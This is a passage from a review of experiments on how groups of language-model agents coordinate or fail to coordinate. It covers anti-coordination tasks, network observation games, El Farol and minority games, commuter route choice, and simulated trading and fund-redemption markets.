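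The prompts that offered a reward also included an instruction to think thoroughly. When Ballestero and colleagues added this instruction to the prompt without a reward, agreement between copies fell from 57 to 45 percent for the 14 models still available. The reward for matching therefore raised agreement by more than the table suggests, and the reward for differing lowered it by less.

Most models understood the task. When differing was rewarded, their written reasoning was mostly about choosing something obscure. But copies of a model tend to consider the same options obscure, so their attempts to avoid common choices made new ones common. When asked for a month, the models chose September in 30 percent of cases, and when asked for a shape, they chose a pentagon in 20 percent.

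An agent can avoid this without predicting its partner. If it picks uniformly at random from n answers, the chance of a match is at most 1/n whatever the partner does. Ballestero and colleagues tested whether models could choose this way by asking them to list 100 valid answers, or every valid answer when the category was months or letters, and then pick one at random. Most models could produce long lists, so a shortage of answers was not the problem.

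Two copies that both followed these instructions agreed 12 percent of the time, less than half as often as when both reasoned about how to differ. If they had chosen perfectly evenly from a common list, they would have agreed about 2 percent of the time. When one copy followed the instructions and the other reasoned about how to differ, they agreed only 4 percent of the time, so much of the gain came from giving the two agents different procedures.

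Other ways to make copies differ had drawbacks or small effects:

- **Mixing models** cut agreement from 27 to 8 percent when differing paid, but also from 72 to 52 percent when matching paid.
- **Temperature**, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, involved the same trade-off. The highest setting reduced agreement under all three conditions and the lowest increased it. Even at the highest setting, people were better at differing.
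- **Personas** based on 50 of the human participants brought copies closer to human behaviour, though people still differed more successfully. Between different models, personas did not improve differing and made matching worse.
- **Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy** improved its results by only about two percentage points, although it then wrote more about randomising.

### Ten agents that watch chosen peers

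In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) let agents observe one another in games with payoffs. Ten copies of one small model, Qwen2.5 7B, played each of six games for 20 rounds, with all agents moving at once. By default, an agent knew only its own history and a summary of the group's last result. The researchers then added between 0 and 90 links, with 90 being enough for every agent to observe every other. Each link let one agent see another's past actions but not its earnings.

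In three of the games, agents did well as a group if they followed sensible behaviour by others:

- **Discovery:** an agent can take a safe reward of 10 or pay 8 to try an option of unknown value, which in fact pays 24. Anyone who sees others keep using it can infer that it is good.
- **Sum guessing:** each agent names a number from 0 to 50, and the group wants the total to hit a hidden target.
- **Stag hunt:** hunting hare pays 12. Hunting stag pays 20 if all ten agents do it and nothing otherwise, so this is a game of complementarity.

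In the other three, what tempted an individual could hurt the group:

- **Public goods:** each agent has 20 tokens. A token put into the common pool returns half a token to the giver and five to the group as a whole.
- **Threshold public goods:** contributions pay nothing until their total over all rounds reaches a hidden level, after which everyone receives a large reward each round.
- **El Farol:** the bar pays 10 to each visitor if fewer than seven agents come and −2 if seven or more do. Staying home pays 1.

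To test whether observation affected choices, Ilami and Heydari estimated how an agent's action changed from one round to the next in response to what its observed peers had just done. They controlled for the agent's own last action and the actions of peers it could not see. A positive response means the agent moved toward the observed peers. The table gives this response and the group's results, converted into averages per agent and round, with slightly more weight on early rounds.

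| Game | Response to observed peers | Result with no links | Result with all 90 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | +0.16 | Earned 14.2 | Earned 15.8 |
| Sum guessing | +0.49 | Missed target by 67 | Missed target by 44 |
| Stag hunt | +0.66 | Earned 16.2 | Earned 18.8 |
| Public goods | +0.38 | Earned 72 | Earned 43 |
| Threshold public goods | +0.49 | Earned 28 | Earned 22 |
| El Farol | −0.10 | Earned 1.5 | Earned 1.0 |

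Agents moved toward the choices they saw their peers make in five games, and away from them in El Farol, the only game with congestion. More links between agents improved results in discovery and sum guessing, made no reliable difference in the stag hunt, and lowered earnings in the other three games.

In the public-goods game, low contributions spread by imitation. Judging from their earnings, agents gave about 13 of their 20 tokens when none were linked and about 6 when all were linked. This result depended on how these agents played and could not have been predicted from the rules alone, since observation could just as well have spread generosity.

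The decline was uneven in the threshold game, where earnings fell as the number of links rose to 40, recovered almost completely by 70 and were lowest at 90. Ilami and Heydari suggest that observation spreads free-riding but also helps agents pass the threshold together. The recovery may not be reliable, because results in the middle of this range varied widely between runs.

These results may not hold for other models or games. Small models copied most in the Music Lab repeat, so a larger one might respond less to its peers. After pilot runs, Ilami and Heydari also chose payoffs that left room for information to help or harm. The El Farol prompt told agents that going was usually the better choice, which made attendance swing. Only one of the games involved congestion, so the results cannot show how often observation does harm when crowding lowers payoffs.

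### How avoiding others can fill the bar

In El Farol, the ten agents together averaged 15 a round with no links and just under 10 with all 90 links. Seeing others seems like it should help most in this game, since agents want to be where others are not. The group earns 64 in a round if six agents go to the bar, but loses 11 if seven go. The agents could have earned 10 a round by staying home every night, and about 40 by each tossing a coin to decide whether to go.

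The poor result without links shows that agents can interfere with one another without seeing any individual peer. Every agent learned the previous round's attendance, so all ten could overshoot together, as the drivers on the two routes did. If attendance alternates between nine and three, the group loses 17 one night and earns 37 the next, an average of 10 per night.

Extra links may make such swings larger by making the agents' information more alike. If each agent sees a different few peers, some may have reason to go while others have reason to stay. When everyone sees everyone, their reasons are nearly the same. This fits the earnings, which were about the same with 25 links as with none, then fell to 12 a round with 70 links and just under 10 with 90.

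The movement test suggests another explanation. An agent was about 10 percentage points less likely to go to the bar next if all the peers it observed had gone than if none had. The same change among peers it could not see lowered its chance of going by about 46 points. Ilami and Heydari attribute this larger drop to the attendance total, which every agent received.

But observed peers count toward attendance too. On average, an agent saw between four and five of the other nine, so if it had reacted only to the total, the two responses should have been about equally strong. The much weaker response to observed peers suggests that agents also imitated the peers they saw going, which partly offset their avoidance of the crowd. Both explanations may be right, and the earnings are not enough to distinguish between them.

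### Two groups with little contact

Ilami and Heydari also fixed the number of links at 40 and changed who saw whom. In the "barbell" network, agents mostly watched others in their own group, and only a narrow connection joined the two groups. In the other networks, a few agents were widely connected, every agent had the same number of links, or agents were mixed more thoroughly.

The barbell network had the lowest average earnings in all three games where extra observation did harm. Its agents earned 33 percent less than those in the best network in El Farol, 30 percent less in public goods and 13 percent less in the threshold game. It stands out most clearly in public goods, because in the other two games the network with equal numbers of links did almost as badly. The division into two groups may therefore not be the cause of the low earnings in those two games.

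Many biologists and social scientists would have expected the opposite in a public-goods game, because in standard models of how cooperation evolves, a tight cluster can protect cooperators. Clustered cooperators earn more than the free-riders around them, and others copy those who earn more. The agents in this case saw what their peers did but not what they earned, so they could copy only what was common. Once low contributions became normal in one group, its members saw few higher ones.

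In El Farol, two groups of five agents could in principle have earned a total of 55 in a night, close to the maximum of 64, if one group had gone to the bar while the other stayed home. But the agents could not tell from the game or the links which group's turn it was, and both groups received the same attendance figure, which gave them the same reason to go or stay.

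## Language-model agents sharing a limited resource

Agents that see only how many others used a resource can't copy any particular agent. If they still act alike, the likely causes are a shared model, similar prompts or the same public record. Mori and Johnson measured how often such agents overload a resource. They ran the El Farol game 43 times, with three or four LLM agents in each run. In every round, each agent decided whether to request one unit. It knew the number of players, the capacity and the attendance in the last five to ten rounds. It gained a point if it requested a unit and there was room, or if it held back and the resource was overloaded. Otherwise it lost a point.

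When four agents shared a resource with room for two, larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded it in 72.5 percent of rounds, and smaller models did so in 53.8 percent. Mori and Johnson compare these figures with agents that each request independently at random, with a probability equal to capacity divided by the number of agents. Here that probability is one half, so three or more agents request in 5 of 16 equally likely outcomes, an overload rate of 31.25 percent. With three agents and room for one, the same method gives 25.9 percent.

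### Too many requests, or requests in step

The calibrated coins keep average demand equal to capacity, but the payoffs give agents a reason to request more often. With four agents and room for two, requesting wins if at most one of the other three requests, while holding back wins only if all three do. If everyone requests with the same probability p, an agent is indifferent when

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² = p³,

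which gives a p of about 0.65. Independent agents in this equilibrium overload the resource in about 57 percent of rounds. The smaller models therefore overloaded it about as often as self-interested agents with well-chosen coins would, and only the larger models did worse. Even 72.5 percent does not require agents to act in step, because four independent agents that each request 74 percent of the time would produce it.

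Other runs point to excess demand too. Three agents with the same personality prompt competed for a single place. Cautious agents overloaded it in 25 percent of rounds, contrarians in 70 percent, trend-followers in 81 percent and optimists in 89 percent. Yet the diversity scores that Mori and Johnson report for these groups imply typical correlations between two agents of only about 0.06 to 0.14, no higher than in their coin-tossing control. The optimists failed mainly because each of them requested too often. (The score counts an agent that always requests as uncorrelated with the others, so it can miss the most extreme kind of similarity.)

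The comparison between larger and smaller models is weak. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the runs differed in several ways, including personalities and the method of adding randomness, and they give no confidence intervals. A one-line change of personality changed overload by up to 64 points, so a modest imbalance in personalities could explain the 19-point gap between model sizes.

The 72.5 percent figure is also hard to reconcile with another reported result. A round is overloaded only if at least three of the four agents request the resource, so if 72.5 percent of rounds were overloaded, the average agent contributed to overload in at least 54 percent of rounds. But 19 of the 20 agents in the four-agent runs with large models belonged to a cluster whose members contributed to overload in 21 percent of rounds on average. The two figures can't both be right unless they come from different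 runs.

A follow-up, *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), used seven agents built on very small models such as GPT-2. Each model forecast the next attendance, and separate code converted the forecast into the probability that the agent would request the resource. Giving the agents different models and the ability to learn increased overload when the resource had room for fewer than about half of them, and reduced it when there was room for more. Johnson concludes that the ratio of capacity to the number of agents determines whether more sophisticated agents do better.

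Agents with no intelligence would show the same reversal. If seven agents toss fair coins whatever the capacity, they overload a resource with two places 77 percent of the time and one with five places 6 percent of the time. If the coins are calibrated to capacity, the rates are 32 and 36 percent. Johnson's simplest agents were calibrated coins, whereas the most sophisticated ones together made about three or four requests even when there was room for more. Johnson advises running identical cheap software when capacity is scarce, but that works only if the software has the right request rate built in, and identical agents that learned for themselves did worst.

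### When the stronger model stops winning

In the minority game, players choose between two sides, and the less crowded side wins. Average demand can't be too high for both sides at once, so correlated choices are easier to detect. Chong and colleagues had eleven agents play the game, some running Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Winners gained a point and losers lost one. Agents saw their own record and which side had won each of the last three rounds.

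The stronger model's advantage should depend on how many agents run it. Suppose that after some history the weaker agents lean toward side A, each choosing it with probability ½ + e. The number e measures how predictable they are. A stronger agent recognises the lean and chooses B with probability q. If a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, a weaker agent's average choice is 2e and a stronger agent's is −(2q − 1). When a share f of the population runs the stronger model, the average choice is

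2e(1 − f) − (2q − 1)f.

While this is positive, A is usually the crowded side and the stronger agents win by choosing B. As f grows, they fill B themselves. The average reaches zero, and their advantage should vanish, at

f* = 2e/(2e + 2q − 1).

Chong and colleagues estimated e as 0.039 from groups of only weaker agents, and q as 0.737 from groups with a single stronger agent. With these values, the formula gives 0.078/0.552, or about 0.14.

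Above that share, the outcome depends on how the stronger agents respond to one another. If they all keep following the same rule, they crowd B and lose. If they could split up so that just enough of them chose B, they would keep a shrinking advantage. The table shows the stronger agents' advantage in points per round, and the advantage that different kinds of behaviour would produce in a group of eleven.

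| Stronger agents | Measured | Shared rule that opposes the crowd | Shared rule that ignores the crowd | Ideal division between sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.01 | +0.10 |
| 2 | −0.02 | +0.02 | −0.05 | +0.23 |
| 3 | −0.04 | −0.06 | −0.11 | +0.21 |
| 6 | −0.33 | −0.30 | −0.28 | +0.36 |

The measured threshold is 0.13, with a 95 percent interval of 0.09 to 0.16. Its match with the predicted 0.14 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the prediction has a range of 0.07 to 0.25. The measured value is also an interpolation between groups with one and two stronger agents, since no group of eleven can have a share of 0.13. It depends, too, on a cut-off that counts the advantage as gone once it falls to 0.05. With a cut-off of zero, the measured threshold is 0.17 and the exact prediction for eleven agents is 0.21.

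The reversal is clearer. When six of the eleven agents ran the stronger model, they did worse than the weaker agents in both runs. But they may not have been trying to outguess anyone. Six agents are a majority of eleven, so if they share any rule for choosing a side based on the last three results, they tend to crowd the side they choose. That is why a rule under which agents ignore the crowd fits almost as well as one under which they go against it.

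The two explanations differ most in what they predict for a lone stronger agent, but the measured advantage in that case is uncertain (0.11, with a standard error of 0.13). A more direct test is also inconclusive. Stronger agents chose against the weaker agents' lean 54 percent of the time, between the 60 percent expected if they opposed the crowd and the 50 percent expected if they ignored it. The correlation between two stronger agents in the mixed groups was 0.22 to 0.25, close to the predicted (2q − 1)², or 0.22, but that prediction is the same whether they oppose the crowd or ignore it.

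Being alike in itself lowered the agents' scores. Groups made up only of the stronger model lost 0.40 points per agent per round. Groups made up only of the weaker model lost 0.26, about the same as the 0.25 that eleven agents choosing by coin toss would lose.

### A private random number

If agents lose because they follow the same rule, they should do better when each sometimes chooses at random. Chong and colleagues therefore gave every agent a private random number between 0 and 1 each round, which it could use or ignore. The correlation between stronger agents fell from 0.24 to 0.01 when there were two of them and from 0.25 to 0.09 when there were six, but hardly changed when there were three. The stronger agents did not regain their advantage, and a lone stronger agent's advantage also disappeared. The six still lost by 0.24 points in the only run.

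One reason is that too few choices followed the number. If agents had used the number like a coin flip, choosing A when it was below one half, they would have matched that rule every time. The stronger agents matched it 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance, which suggests that only about one in six of their choices followed the number.

Randomising at a fixed rate raises the threshold and reduces the loss beyond it, but only a rate that rises with the stronger model's share can remove the loss. In the formula for large populations, stronger agents that make up six in eleven of the population would have to toss coins for more than 86 percent of their choices, so they would hardly be using the model. The test also gave numbers to the weaker agents, whose results improved when they played alone, so it does not isolate their effect on the stronger ones.

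### Fifty commuters and one warning

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested larger groups in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*. Fifty agents running GPT-5.4 mini chose between two identical roads for 60 rounds. A trip took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes multiplied by the share of agents on that road. Trips average 60 minutes if the agents split evenly and 60.8 minutes if each agent tosses a coin. Each agent had a record of its own last five trips, and in three of the four conditions it also received a daily message.

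| Daily message | Average trip | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes | Almost everyone changes road every day |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 minutes | Smaller swings |
| The name of yesterday's less crowded road | 64 minutes | Close to balance |
| That name, with a warning that many others may switch to it | 95 minutes | About 96 percent stay on one road |

In one run without a message, 29 agents took the slower road and 21 took the other. All 29 then switched roads while 19 of the 21 stayed, which produced a split of 48 to 2. The agents had no direct information about anybody else's choices, so they can't have imitated one another. They were copies of one model, and those on the same road were reacting to the same latest trip.

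Telling the language-model agents about the load on both roads reduced the swings. This doesn't hold for all agents, because the same reports made simple simulated learners swing more, while learners without reports stayed near balance.

The warning produced the opposite failure. At a split of 47 to 3, a trip on the crowded road took 95 minutes. An agent that switched alone would have needed only 26, but hardly any switched. In the run that Ezaki and colleagues analysed, 89 percent of the agents' stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching to a road or crowding it. The agents were all avoiding a rush that never came, so they were anti-imitating a crowd they had only predicted.

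Groups of twenty people who received the same tip and warning stayed near balance. In groups of fifteen agents and five people, the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided, and their trips averaged 44 minutes, compared with 80 for the agents. Agents running Claude Haiku or Gemini also followed the tip less after the warning, but they didn't lock onto one road in the same way. Neither did GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning on, so the complete lock-in may be specific to particular models and settings.

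### Groups that correct too much

Agents can overreact together even when they all want the same result. Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026), in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, studied a cooperative game in which 2 to 17 players each submit a number and the total must equal a hidden target. After each of up to fifteen rounds, all players learn whether the total was too high or too low, and in half the games they also learn by how much.

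When they knew the size of the error, human groups corrected about 77 percent of it in the next round on average, while groups of language models corrected 139 percent. At those rates, a human group that starts 100 too low would be 23 too low after one round and 5 too low after two, while a group of models would be 39 too high and then 15 too low.

People also changed their numbers less as they got closer to the target. In groups of ten or more, 19 percent of human players kept the same number for an entire game, which left fewer people to coordinate. No language-model agent did this. Mixing different models made the guesses more varied but did not help. Medium and large mixed groups that knew the size of the error always used all fifteen rounds.

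Maini and colleagues then trained one model to keep its previous number more often. Groups often did best when agents kept their numbers at an intermediate rate, as in the example of drivers on two routes. The models in the main comparison, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were well behind the best available by the time the article appeared.

Traffic simulations also suggest that the size of the response affects whether traffic settles. Sun and Li (2025), in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling*, found that traffic kept fluctuating when language models fully decided how to change routes. It settled near equilibrium when the model only judged which routes had gone well and a fixed rule shifted traffic toward them in ever smaller steps.

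### Groups that coordinate better

The most capable models can sometimes choose different actions without communicating. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told copies of a model that they faced copies of themselves in games played only once. They scored each pair's joint payoff on a scale where 0 is the worst equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy and 1 is the best possible result. In the anti-coordination game, GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86, while several smaller models, including Gemma 3 12B, scored below −0.5.

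Two copies that use the same probabilities can't score that high, because with two options they choose differently at most half the time. Something must therefore have distinguished GPT-5.6 Luna's copies, most likely their positions as Player 1 and Player 2, although Sinishaw and colleagues describe the players as having no index that could break the tie. If labels do explain the result, it shows what a model can do with assigned roles and is weaker evidence about a crowd of agents without them.

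In team games with four to six agents, eight of eleven small models scored below the equilibrium benchmark when sharing a congested resource with two options. With three options, none did clearly better than the benchmark. Sinishaw and colleagues did not test the two frontier models in teams because of cost, so it is unclear whether their success in pairs extends to groups.

Agents also coordinate more easily when the best joint outcome requires everyone to do the same thing. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), agents bid for shares of a network's capacity. Each paid its bid and received a share in proportion to it. Suppose the whole capacity is worth 2 to each of two agents. In equilibrium, both bid 0.5, receive half the capacity and are left with 0.5 after paying. If both bid only 0.1, they receive the same shares and are left with 0.9.

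Agents running Gemini Pro reached such low-bid outcomes with considerable help from the prompt, which explained the benefit of lower bids and told them to signal, match and punish. The resource could not be overloaded, because the rule always divides exactly the capacity available.

With more than two agents, cooperation continued if they could see each other's bids. Yao and colleagues report that the agents behaved erratically if they saw only the total, even though it was enough to work out their own payoffs. Seeing individual bids may have helped because an agent could tell whether the others were matching its own low bid.

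Twenty GPT-4o agents came closer to solving the El Farol problem itself. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed them on a grid with a bar that became uncomfortable when twelve or more were inside. The agents moved one square at a time and could talk to others nearby. In all ten runs, attendance rose and then settled slightly above twelve.

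This result is better evidence of stability than of successful competition for space. The prompt set no goal and offered no points, and agents could stay in an uncomfortable bar without penalty. Movement also took time, so the agents could not all enter or leave at once. Agents outside stayed where they were 81 percent of the time when the bar was crowded and 39 percent when it was not. Takata and colleagues interpret this as waiting for room, but those agents received no report on crowding and couldn't talk to anyone inside. The bar was crowded mainly later in the runs, when the agents still outside had often formed groups of their own. When the researchers replaced the bar with a library, agents went in separately without gathering first, so the setting also changed what they did.

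### Who gets served

Demand for a resource can stay within capacity while some agents never get to use it. In Mori and Johnson's runs, about a quarter of the agents rarely requested a unit, and their longest stretch without receiving one averaged 73.5 rounds. Such stretches may not show up in average rewards. If one agent wins the first 50 rounds and another wins the next 50, their averages are the same as if they had alternated.

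Papadopoulos and colleagues compare the order of wins with a perfect rotation instead. They simulated simple trial-and-error learners, not language models, and found that groups of ten coordinated only about as well as if two of the ten had been taking turns. On one measure, groups of ten scored 92 percent below random play when the learners had no memory of earlier contests, but only 10 percent below it when they did. Memory did not help reliably, since groups of five that had it still scored 76 percent below random play.

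### From eleven agents to a thousand

The correlation between agents' choices can be measured in small groups, but the same correlation increases variation more in a large population. In Chong and colleagues' groups of eleven stronger agents, the average correlation was 0.16. By the variance formula, that raises the standard deviation of the number choosing a given side from 15 percent of the group, if agents chose independently, to 24 percent. Among a thousand agents, the standard deviation would rise from 1.6 to 20 percent.

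The correlation can change with a population's size or composition. It was lower in groups of only the stronger model than in mixed groups. The best evidence that behaviour carries over to larger groups comes from Ezaki and colleagues, who found almost identical average trips in groups of 20 and 50 agents. In both, trips averaged about 71 minutes with travel-time reports and 95 with the warning. The agents reacted to travel times, which depend on the share of agents on a road, so agents in both group sizes had much the same information.

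Overload rates don't carry over to large populations so easily, because a slight excess in average demand causes overload far more often when there are many agents. If every agent independently requests the resource 55 percent of the time and there is room for half of them, four agents overload it in 39 percent of rounds and a thousand do so in 99.9 percent. The 72.5 percent overload rate in Mori and Johnson's four-agent groups therefore can't be used as an estimate for a large system.

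Agents in large deployed populations would also have different models, instructions and past experience, and would seldom all decide at once. In most of these experiments, all the agents choose at once from the same record, which is when overshooting is most likely.

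## AI traders and investors in simulated markets

Three studies have replaced human traders or investors with AI agents, and their conclusions seem to conflict. In the first, language models herded less than people. In the second, more capable models behaved more alike, and they were a steadying influence until false news made them a source of error. In the third, the danger depended on whether agents learned by trial and error or reasoned through the problem.

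### Trading on a private signal

Hansen and Lee gave Cipriani and Guarino's trading task to four language models from 2024 and early 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro. Groups of eight agents again stated what they would do after a good signal and after a bad one. The signals were right 70 percent of the time. Hansen and Lee also ran a version in which the price never moved.

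The models planned to buy on a good signal and sell on a bad one in 61 percent of decisions when the price adjusted fully, 97 percent when it adjusted slowly and over 99 percent when it was fixed. The professionals planned to do so in 46 percent of decisions when the price adjusted fully and 51 percent when it adjusted slowly. Some plans were to make the same trade on either signal, and Hansen and Lee later sorted these by whether the trade went with or against earlier ones.

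| Same trade on either signal | People, price adjusts fully | Models, price adjusts fully | People, price adjusts slowly | Models, price adjusts slowly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the trend | 4.9% | 0% | 6.2% | 0% |
| Against the trend | 8.9% | 9.4% | 2.4% | 0% |
| No trend either way | 5.2% | 0% | 3.4% | 0% |

When the price adjusted fully, the models were contrarian about as often as people. The models never herded, but people seldom did either. When the price adjusted slowly, herding was the best choice in about 40 percent of the professionals' decisions, but they took that opportunity in only 4 percent.

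The agents' written explanations suggest why they didn't herd. In about 63 percent of them, the agent valued the asset from its own signal alone, at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one. In one round, sales had pushed the price down to about 15.5, and two agents planned to buy even after a bad signal because they thought the asset was worth 30. If the price correctly reflected the earlier trades, a bad signal should have lowered the value to about 7, so they were willing to pay a price about twice what the asset was worth.

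Agents that ignore one another can still act alike. In another round, every Claude 3.5 agent declined to trade at a price of 30 after a bad signal, because each ran the same model and calculated that the asset was worth exactly 30.

### Losing money while steadying the market

Ignoring earlier trades can be expensive when the price adjusts slowly. In one round, four purchases and one sale had moved the price only to 62. Claude 3.7 planned to buy after a good signal and sell after a bad one. But given the earlier trades, the asset's expected value was about 96 after a good signal and 83 after a bad one, so the agent should have bought either way. Selling at 62 would have cost it about 21 on average.

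That sale would still have helped later traders, because it would have revealed a bad signal. Suppose eight traders can each buy or sell at a fixed price of 50. Each earns 20 on average if they all follow their own signals, and about 28 if they copy as soon as one side leads by two trades. But copying raises the chance that all eight trade the wrong way from below one in 10,000 to 9 percent. Hansen and Lee therefore suggest that AI traders could lead to fewer bubbles.

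However, a contrarian who buys at 15.5 after either signal reveals no more about its signal than a herding trader does, and pushes the price away from the best estimate of the asset's value. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) raises the wider concern that prices may diverge from real values if AI traders can't infer from others' orders what those traders know.

### Instructions that brought herding back

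Hansen and Lee expected financial firms to tune their models for profit. To imitate this, they added a line to each round's prompt to tell the agents whether it was best to follow the signal or the herd. This gave the agents the answer, which went well beyond asking them to maximise profit.

With slow adjustment, the share of decisions that followed both signals fell from 97 to 19 percent, and herding that the theory recommends rose from zero to 47 percent. Almost all of the remaining reluctance to herd came from Nova Pro, though Hansen and Lee conclude that models in general remain reluctant even when told that herding pays. Nova Pro never made the same trade on both signals, although herding was supposedly best in 87.5 percent of its decisions. Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 herded in 87.5 percent of theirs, exactly as often as the formula behind the prompt recommended, and Claude 3.7 came close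 to its recommended rate.

Average expected earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency per decision. The second figure is probably too high, because the formula appears to count every purchase as new evidence of a good signal, as a naive herder would, even after agents have started buying regardless of their signals.

Reversing the usual meanings of red and green also had a large effect. Replacing the original white for good and blue for bad with green for good and red for bad made little difference. But when red meant good and green meant bad, the share of decisions that followed both signals fell from 61 to 20 percent with full price adjustment and from 97 to 51 percent with slow adjustment. Claude 3.5 traded against its signal every time, Llama 3 often made the same trade whatever its signal, and Claude 3.7 behaved much as before. In a market made up only of Claude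 3.5 agents, every agent would have made the same mistake without influencing the others.

In a conference discussion of Hansen and Lee, the economist Haoyang Liu pointed out that the human data predate 2009 and that the experts who help train models may have taught them not to herd. Liu also asked what private information an AI trader would have in practice, since nearly everything it reads is public. This last objection matters most for stability, because following your own information keeps you independent of others only if they have different information.

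### Similar reasoning in more capable models

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied traders that share information. They split each trader's order into two parts:

order = λ × (value − price) + remainder.

The first part corrects mispricing, and λ measures how strongly the trader responds to it. If an asset worth 120 sells for 100, a trader with a λ of 1.25 buys 25 shares because of the gap. The remainder includes all other reactions, such as those to price trends or analysts' opinions. These reactions may be sensible, but they can move the price away from the asset's true value if many traders share them.

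Seven models responded to the same 64 scenarios, which varied in mispricing, recent trend, volatility and analysts' views. Ross and colleagues measured how strongly the remainders correlated for each of the 21 pairs of models. More capable pairs had higher correlations. Capability and a shared provider together explained 48 or 58 percent of the variation in correlation between pairs, depending on the capability benchmark. Sharing a provider had no clear effect of its own.

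The trend is less certain than it would be with 21 independent pairs, because these pairs all come from the same seven models. Differences in how consistently the models answer may also explain part of the trend. Ross and colleagues averaged five answers per scenario, and if weaker models answer more erratically, more noise remains in their averages. That would lower their correlation with other models even if their underlying views were just as similar.

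Correlated remainders, like correlated requests for a resource, do not cancel out as more agents join. The variance of the traders' average remainder cannot fall below one trader's variance multiplied by the average correlation. Ross and colleagues estimate a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010, which implies a correlation of nearly one half. Even with an unlimited number of traders, the standard deviation of the average remainder would be about 69 percent of a single model's. With eight independent models, it would be 35 percent.

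To check the floor, Ross and colleagues drew groups of two to eight models from their set, with repeats allowed. These repeats would create a floor even if the models were independent, but with seven models it would be only about 0.003. The researchers did not test the floor in large populations of traders.

### Good information and false commentary

Ross and colleagues also simulated a market for 100 rounds. The asset's true value rose from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Some traders used the same language model, and the rest bought and sold at random. The language-model traders saw current and recent prices, their own cash and shares, and a noisy estimate of the asset's value. They did not see one another's orders, although past prices partly reflected those orders.

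With this information, each of the three language models tested kept the market price closer to the true value as it replaced more of the random traders.

| Model | Shares bought per unit of underpricing (λ) | Average distance of price from value when all traders run the model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | 1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | 2.10 |

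Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models, was the worst at keeping the price accurate. Ross and colleagues attribute this to its smaller orders, which corrected mispricing more slowly. A comparison of only three models is weak evidence about the effect of capability in general.

The researchers then showed every agent eight pieces of market commentary in each round. In the control condition, the comments were generic and pointed in different directions. In the other condition, all eight claimed that the value estimate was 25 to 30 percent too high and told agents to use a lower figure. Under that condition, the price in markets with only language-model traders was five to seven times as far from the true value as in a market of random traders.

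Suppose an asset is worth 120 and sells for 100. An agent that reads false comments and takes 25 percent off its estimate thinks the asset is worth 90, so it sells when it should buy. More agents reading the same comments only add to the selling. In the control condition, every order by a language model moved the price toward the true value. With the false commentary, 68 percent of Gemini's orders did so, compared with 54 percent of Haiku's and 42 percent of Sonnet's.

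The agents didn't need to copy each other to make similar mistakes, because they ran the same model and read the same false claim. The experiment can't show how much harm came from everyone reading identical text, because all agents read the same comments in both conditions. If each agent had read a different article making the same false claim, their orders would probably have been just as wrong. A better test would give agents errors in different directions and measure whether they cancel out. The comments also told agents which valuation to use, so they were closer to an instruction than to ordinary news.

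Other experiments support the idea that models follow written opinions more readily than trades. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts Hansen and Lee's results with those of *Fin-Bias*, an experiment in which models largely copied whatever analyst rating appeared in a report, even a fake one.

### Redemptions from a fund

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Ex Machina*, simulated a fund with 50 investors, of whom 30 were AI agents that could redeem their shares early and 20 always stayed. Redeeming paid 1. If W investors redeemed, each one who stayed received

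2θ × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W),

where θ measures the strength of the fund's investments on a scale from 0 to 1. The factor of 1.25 reflects the cost of selling assets quickly, since the fund had to sell assets worth 1.25 to raise 1 in cash.

At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody redeems, 1 if 20 others redeem and 0.79 if all 29 others redeem. Everyone staying and everyone redeeming are therefore both equilibria, as they are for any θ between 0.5 and about 0.77. Whatever others do, redeeming is best below that range and staying is best above it.

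Anand and colleagues compared Q-learning investors with language-model investors. The Q-learners started with no knowledge of the payoffs. Over 500,000 rounds, each kept a running estimate of what redeeming and staying had paid at each level of θ. It usually picked the option with the higher estimate and sometimes experimented. The language-model investors, 30 separate copies of DeepSeek R1, read a description of the payoffs and decided once. Neither kind saw what the others chose, though those choices affected the Q-learners' payoffs.

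When investors knew θ, the Q-learners all redeemed if it was below about 0.56 and all stayed if it was higher. An investor would use the same cutoff if each of the others were equally likely to redeem or stay.

The language models made the theoretically correct choice when θ was outside the middle range but disagreed when it was inside. At θ = 0.55, some expected the others to stay because that was best for everyone, some expected them to play safe, and others gave both options equal odds or formed no belief. The researchers used another language model to extract these beliefs from the written reasoning. All 30 had received the same prompt, with the randomness setting at zero. Anand and colleagues attribute the disagreement to tiny numerical differences between runs. So copies of one model may act differently when a problem has several reasonable answers.

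### Learning too much from bad luck

In a second version, the fund paid its full return with probability θ and nothing otherwise. The average payoff from staying was the same as in the first version, and the language models behaved almost the same way. But the Q-learners now often redeemed even when θ was so high that staying was better whatever the others did.

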